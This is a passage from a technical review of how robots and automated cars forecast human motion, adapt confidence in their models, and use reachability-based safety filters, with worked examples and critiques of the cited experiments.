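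The self-driving car that turned left across an oncoming driver's path relied on such an upper limit. Because the true hypothesis was unknown, the car's planner had to allow for the longest worst-case time under any of the hypotheses.

### Which hypotheses a robot can learn

The study of the left-turning car generalised the method to other learning rules. Bajcsy and colleagues treat the robot's estimate as a moving object and the person's actions as the controls that steer it. They choose a function l(z) that is zero or negative when the estimate is close enough to the target, and calculate backwards from the end of the time window:

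V(z, t) = min { l(z), min over u of V(z′, t + Δt) },

where z′ is the joint state after the action u and one update of the estimate. V is zero or negative if some sequence of actions can bring the estimate to its target in the time that remains. Using a maximum over u instead gives the worst case.

The worst-case result depends on which actions the person is allowed to take. If every action were possible, an oncoming driver could abandon the true goal just to mislead the car. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore allowed only steering actions that had a probability of at least 27% given the driver's true goal. The car observed the driver about 11 times a second, and the calculation covered 20 observations.

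The solution also contains the actions that produce the fastest and slowest learning. In a simulated living room with two possible goals, the person who made their goal clear soonest moved sharply to the side at the start instead of taking the direct route. The person who concealed it longest walked in a zigzag, though people can also zigzag for other reasons, such as to get around furniture.

Another example used a robot that learns by gradient descent, which means that it shifts a single estimate a little after each observation instead of keeping a list of probabilities. The estimate was a weight w between 0 and 1. Low values describe a person who mainly wants to reach the goal, and high values one who mainly wants to stay away from obstacles. Bajcsy and colleagues calculated which values the robot could learn from different starting points, and how soon:

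| Starting estimate | What the robot has to learn | Earliest time |
|---|---|---|
| w = 0.9 | The person mainly wants to reach the goal (w = 0.1) | About 4.7 s |
| w = 0.25 | Any other value of w | Under 2.2 s |

The difference arises because the simulated person started where obstacles blocked the direct path, so even someone who cared only about the goal first had to walk around them. This detour seemed to confirm the assumption of a robot that started out assuming people avoid obstacles. A designer could use such a table to choose the starting estimate, though the times are again best cases.

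The shortest detection time matters for replanning too. Bajcsy and colleagues point out that if a robot's replanning interval is longer than this, it can't react quickly enough to unmodelled behaviour. In their bookshop example, the shortest detection time was as low as 0.9 seconds, and the drones replanned at least every 0.3 seconds, well within the limit.

### The cost of including the belief

Solving the Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid takes much more computation with each dimension added to the state. In the 2019 talk, Bajcsy gave the example of a grid with 1,000 points per dimension, which has a million points in two dimensions, a billion in three and a trillion in four. A position on the floor has two dimensions, and a belief over two goals adds a third, because one goal's probability determines the other's.

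Each additional goal adds a dimension to the joint state. With the eight goals that Lu and colleagues used for one of their planners, the state would have nine dimensions, and even a coarse grid with ten points along each would have a billion points. Including five values of β for each goal would raise the total to 41 dimensions, too many for any grid. This is a serious obstacle to the most direct way of combining the set with adaptive β.

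Bajcsy and colleagues nevertheless found that the set took less computation than the Bayesian forecast in one case, when the person can change goals on the way. Their Bayesian predictor considered every possible sequence of goals. With two goals, the number of sequences doubles with each time step, so forecasts longer than 1.8 seconds became impractical. The computation needed for the set grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast.

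But the Bayesian predictor doesn't have to list the sequences. The person's next step depends only on their current position and goal, so the software can store one probability for each combination of the two and update these probabilities at every time step. The computation then also grows in proportion to the forecast's length, and it grows far more slowly with the number of goals than the computation for the set does. The forecast therefore takes less computation than the set, while the set's advantage is its robustness to a wrong model.

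Faster solvers can reduce the delay for small problems. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs in real time on a graphics processor. For larger problems, neural networks can replace the grid.

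## Predicting several people fast enough

An occupancy forecast needs less computation than a belief-augmented reachable set, but it can still be too slow for a robot tracking several people. Exact inference goes through every combination of position, step, goal and β, and repeats this for each future time step and each person.

With a real robot, Lu and colleagues used 21 goals, five values of β, 96 possible actions, six future time steps and a grid of 418 by 195 cells, which gives about 4.9 billion combinations per person. A program can skip the cells that someone walking at 1.42 m/s can't have reached yet, but roughly 350 million combinations remain.

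A joint forecast, which gives a probability to every arrangement of people, grows much faster. On the same grid, two people can occupy 6.6 billion pairs of positions, and five people can form more than 10²⁴ arrangements.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a person and a robot move towards each other, the person at 1.4 m/s and the robot at 1 m/s. The gap closes at 2.4 m/s, so if a forecast takes 0.1 seconds to compute, the two are 0.24 m closer by the time the planner receives it. Lu and colleagues use almost the same numbers and point out that this distance is a sizeable part of the width of a human body.

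The delay can be twice as long if the person turns just after the software has read their position. The current forecast then misses the turn, and the next one may not be ready for another 0.2 seconds. The gap may shrink by 0.48 m before the planner starts.

Speed also matters because Fisac and colleagues rely on frequent replanning to make up for their optimistic estimate of a plan's risk, and replanning only helps if new forecasts arrive in time.

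### One forecast per person

SCAFFOLD, Bajcsy and colleagues' framework for several robots among several people, keeps a separate belief about each person's goals and β and uses it to forecast that person's occupancy. Because it forecasts people separately instead of jointly, computation grows only in proportion to the number of people.

For each planned position, the planner needs the probability of a collision with anyone, which is

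P(any collision) = 1 − Π P(no collision with person i, given none with persons 1 to i − 1).

These conditional probabilities would again require a joint forecast. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore treat the people as independent:

P(any collision) ≈ 1 − Π (1 − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the forecast probability that person i is close enough for a collision, allowing for the robot's tracking error bound. If three people each pose a risk of 0.4%, the combined risk is 1.2%. A planner with a 1% threshold rejects the position, although it would accept the same position if only one of them were present.

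Treating people as independent in this formula does very little harm to safety. The true risk can't exceed the sum of the individual risks, and when the formula gives 1%, that sum is at most 1.005%. But the formula can make the robot too cautious. If two friends always walk together and each poses a risk of 0.8%, the formula gives 1.6%, while the true risk may be close to 0.8%. The more serious problem is that each person's forecast ignores the other people, so the pᵢ themselves may be wrong.

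The robots avoid each other by planning in a fixed order of priority. The first robot plans around people and fixed obstacles and sends its plan to the others. The second treats that plan, widened by the first robot's tracking error bound, as a moving obstacle, and each later robot does the same with the plans of all the robots before it. If each of five robots has 1,000 possible positions, a joint search would involve 10¹⁵ arrangements, while each separate search involves 1,000 positions.

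The drawback is that a high-priority robot never makes way for the others, so a low-priority robot may have to wait or may find no acceptable plan. The robots also need a fast and reliable network, because a robot that receives a plan late will steer around the wrong positions.

### Tests with two people and with ten

Bajcsy and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD with two quadcopters and two volunteers. A laptop did all the computation, and the forecasts covered the next 2 seconds. The volunteers had to walk around each other to reach their goals, an interaction the model didn't include. When they did, the forecasts widened and one quadcopter waited for a person to pass. Once the volunteers had passed each other, the forecasts narrowed again and the quadcopters finished their flights.

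The simulation had five robots and ten pedestrians in a 25 by 20 m area of the Berkeley campus. A forecast for one person took 0.15 seconds on average, and a robot needed 0.23 seconds to plan, regardless of its priority. All the robots reached their goals within 98 seconds.

Making the ten forecasts one after another would take 1.5 seconds, so three quarters of the 2-second forecast period would be over before the planner could start. The forecasts don't depend on each other, so a computer with several processors can make them in parallel. Even then, one forecast and one plan together take 0.38 seconds. At the closing speed in the earlier example, the robot and the person would get 0.91 m closer in that time.

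These tests show that the parts of the framework can run together. They provide less evidence about safety, because Bajcsy and colleagues compared SCAFFOLD with no other method and gave no figures for how close the robots came to people. The simulated pedestrians also moved away from the robots, which made the robots' task easier than it would be under the usual assumption that people don't react.

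### Can low confidence replace a model of interaction?

Bajcsy and colleagues hypothesize that ignoring interactions between people is acceptable because changes in model confidence will compensate. When two people step around each other, their steps fit the model poorly, so confidence in the model drops, the forecasts widen, and the robots keep more distance. The flight with two volunteers is consistent with this hypothesis.

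The paper's description of the simulation wrongly states that interactions lead to higher estimates of β. By its own formula, a higher β makes the forecast narrower. Interactions should widen the forecast, so they should lower β.

The main weakness of the argument is that confidence falls only after someone has departed from the model. Suppose two people 4 m apart walk straight towards each other at 1 m/s each. Their separate forecasts put them both in the same place 2 seconds later. One of them will almost certainly step aside, but neither forecast accounts for this. With the settings from the earlier smoothing example, the predicted chance of a step to the left would still be only 1.1%. A drone hovering beside their path would get no warning until one of them had started to move towards it. The software has both positions and could predict the encounter, but it doesn't use one person's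 position to forecast the other's steps.

Some interactions may even raise confidence. If one person stops to let the other pass, the software in the drone example counts the pause as evidence for the model.

In a dense crowd, people constantly adjust to each other, so the robot's confidence in its predictions could stay low for everyone. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) attributes the freezing robot problem partly to overly cautious forecasts that together block every route. *TRACER* (2026) predicts people's joint response to several robots. Low confidence is a reasonable fallback for an occasional encounter like the one between the two volunteers, but in a crowd it would probably stop the robot.

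### Replacing the grid with samples

With a grid, the software also spends much of its time on places where the person is unlikely to be. The alternative is sampling, which simulates a limited number of possible walks, called particles, and counts where they end up. The project page of Fisac and colleagues lists sampling as a next step, and Agand, Taherahmadi and colleagues took up the idea in *Human Navigational Intent Inference with Probabilistic and Optimal Approaches* (2022).

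They needed it because their model of the person included heading and speed as well as position, and a four-dimensional grid was too slow. *Probabilistic And Optimal Human Navigational Intent Prediction* (Taherahmadi, 2022), a master's thesis on the same work, illustrates the benefit of including speed with two people who start from the same spot, with a near goal and a far one ahead of them. The faster walker is more likely to be heading for the far goal, but a model with a fixed walking speed can't use this difference to predict their goals.

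The Q-value is based on the shortest time in which the person could reach the goal. The software computes these times in advance for one goal, then shifts and rotates the result to fit any other, so it doesn't need a fixed set of goals. It spreads 50 possible goals over the floor and gives more weight to those that fit the person's steps. While the model fits, the software moves the goals slightly at random. When the mismatch exceeds a threshold, it places them again, so it may find a destination that nobody listed.

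The evidence that this improves the forecasts is weak. In simulated walks, the particle method had an error of about 0.85 m along each axis when it predicted 0.6 seconds ahead, while the baseline, the 2020 confidence-aware predictor, had errors of 1.52 m and 1.43 m. But the simulated people moved according to the particle method's own model. At that model's top speed of 2.2 m/s, they could cover only 1.32 m in 0.6 seconds, so a predictor that assumed they stood still would have had smaller errors than the baseline. At 0.2 seconds ahead, the baseline had smaller errors than the particle method. On recordings of real people, the particle method had errors of about 2.3 cm, compared with 3.2 cm and 3.7 cm for the baseline, but Taherahmadi gives these results only for 0.2 seconds ahead.

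Taherahmadi describes the method as real-time but reports no computing times. Lu and colleagues write that it could not run in real time. Mo Chen supervised the thesis and is an author of both papers, so the later statement is probably more reliable.

### Moving thousands of particles at once

Lu and colleagues went back to a two-dimensional position and a fixed goal set, and used far more particles. Their software makes a forecast in four steps:

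1. It places 8,192 particles at the person's current position.
2. It draws a goal and a value of β for each particle from the joint belief. If the combination of the window and β = 10 has a probability of 44%, about 3,600 particles get it.
3. For each future time step, it draws an action for every particle from the noisy-rational formula, using that particle's goal and β, and moves the particle accordingly.
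4. It smooths the particles with a bell curve to close small gaps, and adds up their weight in each grid cell to get the occupancy forecast.

Each particle keeps its goal and β for the whole forecast, so the result approximates the weighted average of complete forecasts described earlier. Both methods simplify by assuming that the belief stays fixed during the forecast. The particles keep their exact positions from step to step, and the software uses the grid only for the output, so rounding errors don't build up.

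With 96 actions and six time steps, the software evaluates about 4.7 million action probabilities per forecast, compared with roughly 350 million combinations for the exact method. Adding goals or values of β doesn't increase the 4.7 million, but it slightly increases the work of updating the belief. The particles don't affect each other, so a graphics processor can move them all at once.

Sampling makes the forecast slightly inaccurate. Before smoothing, an estimate of a 1% risk from 8,192 particles will usually be between 0.8% and 1.2%, which is accurate enough for a planner. With the 200 particles that Taherahmadi used, there is a 13% chance that no particle would show an event with a 1% risk. Both numbers of particles are too small to estimate much rarer events reliably. Even with 8,192 particles, 44% of forecasts would miss a 0.01% risk entirely.

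### How large the speed-up is

Lu and colleagues timed the method for one person, with ten goals and five values of β. They ran it on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor, with and without compilation, which translates the Python program into optimised machine instructions. The table gives the time per forecast in seconds.

| Setting | 2 time steps | 6 time steps | 10 time steps |
|---|---|---|---|
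| Ordinary processor, not compiled | 0.130 | 1.242 | 2.493 |
| Ordinary processor, compiled | 0.050 | 0.139 | 0.229 |
| Graphics processor, not compiled | 2.826 | 3.022 | 3.253 |
| Graphics processor, compiled | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.008 |

A ten-step forecast takes 0.008 seconds, a rate of about 125 forecasts a second. In the earlier example, the gap between the person and the robot would shrink by only 2 cm during one forecast.

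The reported 300-fold speed-up compares the last row with the first, which is a weak baseline because nobody would need to run uncompiled Python on a robot. Compilation alone makes the program about 11 times as fast on an ordinary processor, and the graphics processor speeds it up by a further factor of about 29. Lu and colleagues say that even their slowest version on an ordinary processor would be much faster than exact inference, but they give no measurements for exact inference.

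### In a room with up to five people

Lu and colleagues then tested two planners on their wheeled robot. Both used forecasts that covered 3 seconds in half-second steps.

| | Path search (ANA*) | Sampling controller (MPPI) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 2 |
| Goals in the set | 21 | 8 |
| Forecasts per second | 11 | 45 |
| New plans per second | 10 | 30 |
| Robot speed | 0.7 m/s on average | Up to 1.1 m/s |

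The sampling controller tries many random variations of its current plan and combines them, giving more weight to those that score better. Lu and colleagues found that it reacted to changes in the forecast much faster than the path search did.

With five people, the software took about 0.09 seconds to update all the forecasts, almost as long as the delay in the earlier example. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the number of people and goals and to the time needed to display the forecasts. The software also handled the people one after another. It could in principle move everyone's particles at the same time, since particles for different people are independent too.

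With two people, the camera became the bottleneck. It supplied new positions 30 times a second, so many of the 45 forecasts a second can't have used new positions. The time steps could also have been shorter. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 0.7 m in half a second, and judging by the timing results, extra steps would have added very little computing time.

The planners were less strict than Fisac and colleagues' drone. They used a collision threshold of 10% instead of 1%, and a plan that exceeded it received a large penalty but wasn't ruled out. To combine the forecasts for several people, the software took the highest probability in each grid cell. If five people each have a 3% chance of being in the same cell, this gives 3%, while SCAFFOLD's formula gives 14%. If the path search found no collision-free path in time, the robot kept following its previous path, which it had planned using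 older forecasts.

The tests show that a robot can move at close to walking speed with forecasts of this kind. Lu and colleagues didn't run the same robot with slower forecasts, so the tests don't show how much the faster ones contributed to safety.

### Forecasts that filled the room or went through obstacles

Even with a 10% threshold, forecasts for several people could block most of the free space. Suppose a collision is possible whenever a person is inside a 1 m² area around the robot. One person's forecast can then put at most 10 m² of robot positions over the threshold at any moment. Forecasts for five people could block up to 50 m² of the 51.8 m² room. With a 1% threshold, the limit would be 100 m² per person, so a single uncertain forecast could block the whole room.

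Lu and colleagues freed up space by giving fast actions an extremely low Q-value whenever a person was standing still.

Some forecasts also passed through obstacles. Lu and colleagues attribute this to their choice of Q-value, which in their example depends on the squared straight-line distance to the goal and ignores any obstacles on the way. Such a forecast assigns probability to places where nobody can walk and too little to the route around them. Ignoring obstacles also affects confidence, because someone who walks around a shelf appears to be taking a detour. They plan to include obstacles in the Q-value. For fixed furniture, the software could do most of that computation in advance.

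Squaring the distance also makes the forecast narrower the farther the person is from the goal, an effect they don't discuss. At β = 0.1, a one-metre step towards the goal is about 25 times as likely as a step in the opposite direction when the goal is 8 m away, but only 1.5 times as likely when it is 1 m away. Even the lowest β on the list may therefore give a fairly narrow forecast when the person is far from the goal, which is a problem if the robot relies on a low β to make it cautious.

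To prevent near misses, Lu and colleagues suggest adding a tracking error bound, which would cover the robot's deviations from its plan but not errors in the forecast or in the camera's estimate of where people are. They also noticed that people often changed their behaviour in response to the robot, which the model doesn't allow for.

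## People who react to the robot

In the original method, Fisac and colleagues assume that the person ignores the robot, so their formula leaves out the robot's position and plans. This assumption did not hold for the people who changed their behaviour around Lu and colleagues' robot.

The researchers assume that people do not react to the robot. They defend this for small drones that do jobs such as indoor surveillance and should disturb people as little as possible. If someone does step aside, the drone benefits, but its plan never depends on this. The argument is reasonable where the robot has room to go around people, but a car merging into dense traffic depends on other drivers to let it in.

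Drivers respond to what an automated car does. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, analysed a virtual-reality study in which 50 people drove up to a junction at about the same time as an automated car. A car programmed never to yield crossed first in 185 of 195 trials, while one programmed always to yield crossed first in 48 of 199. Part of this difference comes from the cars' programming, but the drivers also used the pedals differently. In one layout, they braked when the yielding car came close but accelerated with the never-yielding car, because it would soon be out of their way.

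### When making room looks like a mistake

Suppose a robot car starts to merge in front of a driver, who can keep their speed or slow down. A model that ignores the robot might assign a reward of 0 to keeping speed and −2 to slowing down, because slowing down delays the driver. β can be 0.1, 1 or 20, and each value is equally likely at first. If the driver slows down, the probability that β = 20 falls from 33% to almost zero.

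As with the coffee spill, the model leaves out what explains the person's action. The driver is making room for the robot to merge, but the model doesn't include the merging car, so the robot becomes cautious and gives up the merge.

### Leaders and followers

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) keeps the confidence estimate but includes the robot in the model of the human. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which a leader chooses first, anticipating how a follower will respond. Each player has its own reward, so both can gain from avoiding a crash.

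A human follower takes the robot's plan as given:

P(u_H | x, u_R; β) ∝ exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R)).

A human leader expects the robot to adapt:

P(u_H | x; β) ∝ exp(β R_H(x, u_H, u_R\*(u_H))).

x is the joint state of the two cars, and u_H and u_R are two-second sequences of acceleration and steering. R_H is the driver's total reward for such a sequence and replaces the Q-value. It combines speed, comfort, staying in lane, progress and avoiding collisions, with weights learned from recorded driving. u_R\*(u_H) is the robot's best response to the driver's choice.

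The software doesn't know which role the driver has taken, so it keeps a joint belief over the two roles and three values of β, and updates all six probabilities with Bayes' rule. In the merging example, a leader has the same rewards as a driver modelled alone. For a follower the rewards swap, because keeping speed now risks a collision. The first time the driver slows down, the probability that they are a follower rises from 50% to 81%, while the three values of β stay equally likely. Further observations then raise the confidence too:

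| After the driver has slowed down three times | Driver modelled alone | Driver as leader or follower |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in β = 0.1 | 98% | 13% |
| Belief in β = 1 | 2% | 35% |
| Belief in β = 20 | practically 0% | 51% |
| Predicted chance of slowing down again | 44% | 89% |

Assigning leader and follower roles in advance is risky. Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026), in *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, ran Stackelberg controllers with fixed roles on one-tenth-scale cars at a junction. A leader and a follower crossed in turn, two followers both stopped, and two leaders collided. In the earlier simulation, one of the two leaders had supposedly yielded, but the cars' centres came within 2.3 cm of each other, so the cars would have overlapped there too.

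### The backward reachable tube

Tian and colleagues use the inferred role and β in a safety monitor, a layer that lets the planner drive but takes over when a collision could become unavoidable. The monitor therefore has to calculate where that point is. It does so with a game in which the robot tries to keep the cars apart and the human tries to make them collide:

V(x) = max (over the robot's actions) min (over the human's actions) of the smallest separation within the next T seconds.

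The separation is zero or negative when the cars touch. The backward reachable tube is the set of joint states x with V(x) ≤ 0. From these states, nothing the robot does can guarantee that it avoids a collision. Solving a Hamilton-Jacobi equation backwards in time from the collision states gives this set.

Suppose a robot car follows a human-driven car, both at 10 m/s. The driver can brake at up to 8 m/s² and the robot at up to 5 m/s². If the driver brakes as hard as possible, their car stops after 6.25 m. The robot needs 10 m, even if it starts braking at the same instant. At this speed, every gap shorter than 3.75 m is therefore in the tube.

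While the joint state is outside the tube, the planner has full control. When the state reaches the edge, the monitor replaces the planner's command with the action that best keeps V up against the worst human action. Here, the robot brakes fully. The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the monitor uses only the current state. Tian and colleagues assume that the robot measures this state accurately.

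Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement a safety filter in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. They note that switching at the edge restricts the planner as little as possible, but if the planner keeps steering back towards the edge, control can switch rapidly between the planner and the safety controller and make the motion erratic.

A planner that avoids a forward reachable set has to stay away from everywhere the human could go, as if the robot couldn't respond later. The tube accounts for the robot's evasive action, so it usually rules out less. But it is still computed as if the human were trying to cause a collision. During a merge, it rules out states that would be unsafe if the other driver sped up to close the gap, even when that driver is visibly slowing down, so the monitor may abort the merge.

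### Dropping unlikely actions

Tian and colleagues keep the worst-case game but let the human choose only from actions that the model considers likely enough. The calculation has four steps:

1. The software generates a set of possible two-second trajectories for the human.
2. It calculates the probability of each one, averaged over roles and values of β according to the current belief, and drops those with a probability of 0.001 or less.
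3. It finds the lowest and highest acceleration and steering rate that occur at any moment in the remaining trajectories.
4. It looks up the tube for a human who can do anything within these limits at any time. The software computes a collection of tubes in advance, because solving the equation while driving would take too long.

The third step adds some caution because the tube also covers a driver who switches suddenly between the remaining trajectories, for example from braking at 3 m/s² to accelerating at 1 m/s².

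In the car-following example, lowering the assumed limit on the driver's braking from 8 to 6 m/s² reduces the critical gap from 3.75 to 1.67 m. The robot can then drive closer, but it is protected only if the limit is right. If the gap is 2 m and the driver brakes at 8 m/s², a collision is unavoidable, even though the monitor classified the state as safe.

Adapting β is meant to prevent this. When the driver's behaviour fits neither role, the belief moves to the lowest β, which makes all trajectories about equally likely. The software then drops none of them, so the limits again cover everything the car can physically do, and the monitor goes back to using the full worst-case tube.

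The full tube can return before confidence collapses completely. Suppose there are 100 candidate trajectories and β = 0.1 makes them all equally likely, at 1% each. A belief of just over 10% in β = 0.1 is then enough to keep every trajectory above the 0.001 threshold. By this measure, the monitor would still use the full tube after the three slowdowns in the table, where the belief in β = 0.1 was 13%. A fourth slowdown would lower the belief to 8%, below that level.

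A long period of cooperation has the opposite effect. After ten slowdowns, the belief in β = 0.1 would be only 0.2%. If the driver then stopped making room, that belief would rise to 4% after one observation and 13% after two, so the full tube would return only after the second. A robot has the same weakness when a person walks straight towards a known goal and then turns away.

The fallback also depends on the list of trajectories. If 1,000 or more candidates were equally likely, each would have a probability of at most 0.001, and the rule would drop all of them just when it should keep them all. The list must also include the hardest braking and sharpest steering, because the limits can't be wider than the trajectories they come from.

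Another difficulty arises when the monitor takes over, because the software predicts how the driver will respond to the planner's intended manoeuvre, which the robot is no longer carrying out. A driver who would have slowed down for a merging car may speed up when that car brakes and pulls back. The next update can correct the prediction, but until then the tube is based on a response to the abandoned manoeuvre.

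### Simulated merges and lane changes

Tian and colleagues compared the adaptive tube with the full one in simulations of merging into a roundabout and changing lanes on a highway. One kind of driver followed the Stackelberg model, and another followed it with noise. A third, representing a distracted driver, ignored the robot and kept the same controls throughout. Each row of the table is an average over 20 interactions. Overrides measure how often the safety controller was active.

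| Scenario | Driver | Overrides, full tube | Overrides, adaptive tube | Gain in the robot's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | Follows the model | 23.3 | 4.7 | 27.75% |
| Roundabout | Noisy | 29.8 | 7.3 | 18.26% |
| Roundabout | Distracted | 42.1 | 41.7 | 0.06% |
| Highway | Follows the model | 28.3 | 9.2 | 24.26% |
| Highway | Noisy | 43.2 | 17.4 | 14.83% |
| Highway | Distracted | 64.8 | 62.3 | 0.13% |

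No collisions occurred with either monitor in any condition. With a cooperative driver in the roundabout, the adaptive tube reduced overrides by four fifths. The paper defines the override figures as numbers of time steps but describes this reduction as about 20%, which makes more sense if the figures are percentages of all time steps.

The results for the distracted driver matter more for safety. The robot's planner always assumed the human was a follower, so its plans were wrong for this driver. The monitor detected that the assumption fit poorly and intervened almost as often as the worst-case version.

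Tian and colleagues then removed one part of the method at a time in the roundabout scenario. Without β, the software inferred only the driver's role and could not lower its confidence in the game. With the distracted driver, overrides fell to 11.3, but the collision figure rose to 25, presumably a percentage, which would mean 5 of 20 interactions. The estimated limits no longer contained the driver's actions.

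The other version kept β but, as Fisac and colleagues do, modelled the driver as someone who ignores the robot. With a driver who followed the game, it had no collisions but 24.7 overrides, compared with 4.7 for the complete method and 23.3 for the full tube. The robot's reward was about 29% higher with the complete method. The gap between this version and the complete method directly shows how much worse the robot does when it assumes that people don't react. The driver's cooperation kept confidence low, so estimating β brought no benefit over worst-case reasoning.

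These comparisons show clearly what each part contributes, but they are weaker evidence of how safe the monitor would be on a road. With no collisions in 20 interactions, the true collision rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The evidence that β prevents collisions is also weak. If the versions with and without β were equally safe, five collisions in 40 interactions would all happen with the same version about 5% of the time.

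The choice of drivers matters more than the sample size. Two of the three types came from the same model that the software used to interpret them, so the large reductions in overrides show how the software performs when its model is right. The distracted driver departed from the model, but did so consistently from the start. A harder test would be a driver who makes room for several seconds and then closes the gap.

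### Two hundred recorded interactions

To compare the tubes with real driving, Tian and colleagues took 200 interactions between pairs of cars from traffic recordings. They treated one car in each pair as the robot and replayed both drivers' movements. As a benchmark, they computed a third tube from the highest and lowest controls the other driver actually used over the next two seconds, which no real monitor could know in advance.

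The adaptive tube exceeded the benchmark tube's area by much less than the full tube did, and it flagged fewer of the recorded interactions as unsafe. Even the benchmark tube flagged some, because human drivers accept situations in which a hostile driver could cause a crash.

This supports the claim that the adaptive monitor would interfere less in ordinary traffic. Tian and colleagues also conclude that it preserves safety, since its tube was larger than the benchmark on average. That doesn't follow, because the tube could still have been too small at times, and a larger tube may not cover all of a smaller one.

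The two recorded drivers had reacted to each other, but replaying their data can't show how anyone would have reacted to the robot, which was also true of the drone experiment. Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers*, regard even simulated drivers that respond to the vehicle as only a proxy for real drivers, and note that the simple driver models common in this field misrepresent how people drive.

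### When a dropped action happens after all

Later monitors also drop unlikely actions, but make the risk of doing so clearer. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) criticises earlier methods for holding the model of the human fixed while they calculate what is safe. Tian and colleagues' tube does this too, since its limits stay the same for the full two seconds. Hu and colleagues instead make the robot's belief part of the state, as the belief-augmented reachable set does. Their calculation covers how the belief could change, including when a human deliberately keeps their intentions unclear.

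Their guarantee depends on an assumption they call the inference hypothesis. People come in several types, such as pedestrians and Segway riders, and each type has its own range of possible movements. The software ignores a type while its probability is below a threshold. The hypothesis is that a person never makes a movement that only the ignored types could make.

Hu and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated road crossings per condition, with a problem small enough to solve accurately on a grid:

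| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time, hypothesis broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief included | 0% | 3.3% | 4.8 s |
| Full worst case | 0% | 0% | 6.3 s |
| Most likely type only | 11% | 16.4% | 4.5 s |

The policy that included the belief took about a quarter less time than the worst-case policy, but its guarantee stopped holding as soon as the human did something the software had ruled out.

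*Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) studied a version of the problem with 18 state variables, too many for a grid, so neural networks approximated the solution. The simulated human had learned to cause collisions, partly by moving in ways that kept the robot's belief close to uniform. The filter that included the belief kept 94.3% of 1,000 trials safe and completed 99.8% of them in time. A filter that used only physical states kept 77.7% safe and completed 37.6%. An exact worst-case filter had no failures in the smaller problem, so the physical-state filter's failures here probably reflect errors in the neural network, or starting positions from which no action was safe against such a human.

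The human went outside the predicted limits in 475 of a further 20,000 trials, and 338 of those 475 (71%) ended in a safety failure. Of the other 19,525 trials, only 100 (about 0.5%) ended in one. Hu therefore trained a classifier to recognise starting situations in which the inference is likely to go wrong, and let the filter operate only in the others. This reduced the failures from 438 to 107 in 20,000, and the inference was wrong in 101 of those 107. The statistical guarantee Hu derives from these trials assumes that the filter doesn't change how people behave, a problem that also affects calibrated error bounds.

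A robot can also influence people deliberately. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) simulates a robot arm and a human arm reaching for objects on the same table. The software predicts how the human will respond to each robot plan and turns the likely responses into limits, as Tian and colleagues did. The robot could then reach for an object early and rely on the human to pick another.

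Over 1,000 trials, the robot took 1.9 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds when it used a worst-case controller. The collision rates were 1.9% and 1.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Safety was unaffected when the human never changed their choice, but the collision rate doubled to 3.8% when the human always went for the object the robot seemed to want. Pandya and colleagues suggest that the robot could switch to the worst-case controller when its predictions become poor. Estimating β provides a gradual version of that switch.

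### Testing with people

All these tests of monitors used simulated or recorded humans. Scarì and colleagues found that experiments with real participants are becoming more common for controllers that model interaction, but they are usually small. The study that introduced one of the most influential of these controllers had eight participants.

*Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment on a related problem. In it, 83 people drove in a racing simulator, some with a filter that took over at the last moment and some with one that adjusted their steering and braking gradually. Drivers with the gradual filter felt more in control and more comfortable, and it prevented failures at least as well. But because the participants were driving the filtered car themselves, the experiment doesn't show how someone in another car would respond to a sudden takeover,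 and a merging robot's safety depends on that response.

The simulator that Broaddus and colleagues used would suit such a test, because its automated cars already respond to a human driver in real time. Participants could make room for a merging car, or begin to and then stop, while the monitor was running.

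## Adding confidence to learned predictors

The methods described so far compute the probability of an action from a Q-value or a reward. A neural predictor instead takes in past positions, and often a map, and outputs a probability distribution over future motion. It has no explicit goal and no Q-value for β to multiply.

In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, Kensuke Nakamura and Somil Bansal adapt β to networks that predict a bell curve over a driver's steering rate and acceleration. They divide the predicted covariance, which describes the spread, by β:

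u ~ N(μ, Σ/β), with β between a lowest value β_low and 1.

Here μ is the network's best guess and Σ is its covariance. For a single quantity with standard deviation σ, the probability density is proportional to exp(−β(u − μ)²/2σ²). This is the noisy-rational formula with −(u − μ)²/2σ² as the Q-value. At β = 1, the maximum, the network's forecast is unchanged, and smaller values of β widen it.

### How far the bell curve widens

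Suppose the network predicts that a car's acceleration will be 0, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s². At β = 0.03, the lowest value in the paper's tests, the variance rises from 1 to 33.3 and the standard deviation rises to about 5.8 m/s². The probability that the driver brakes or accelerates by more than 3 m/s² rises from 0.3% to 60%.

The software keeps a belief over only two values, 0.03 and 1, which start at 50% each. After each observed action it applies Bayes' rule, and it smooths the belief as Fisac and colleagues do. It then combines the two values into one:

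β = 0.03 b(0.03) + 1 b(1).

The table shows the result without smoothing, if the network keeps predicting an acceleration of 0.

| Observed acceleration | Belief in β = 1 | Combined β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 0.52 | 1.4 m/s² |
| 0, as predicted | 85% | 0.86 | 1.1 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² | 6.8% | 0.096 | 3.2 m/s² |
| 3 m/s² twice in a row | 0.5% | 0.035 | 5.3 m/s² |

Combining the values lets the forecast widen gradually instead of jumping between two widths. It also makes the software less cautious after a single unexpected acceleration. If the software averaged the two bell curves, as Fisac and colleagues average their forecasts, the standard deviation after one acceleration of 3 m/s² would be 5.6 m/s² instead of 3.2.

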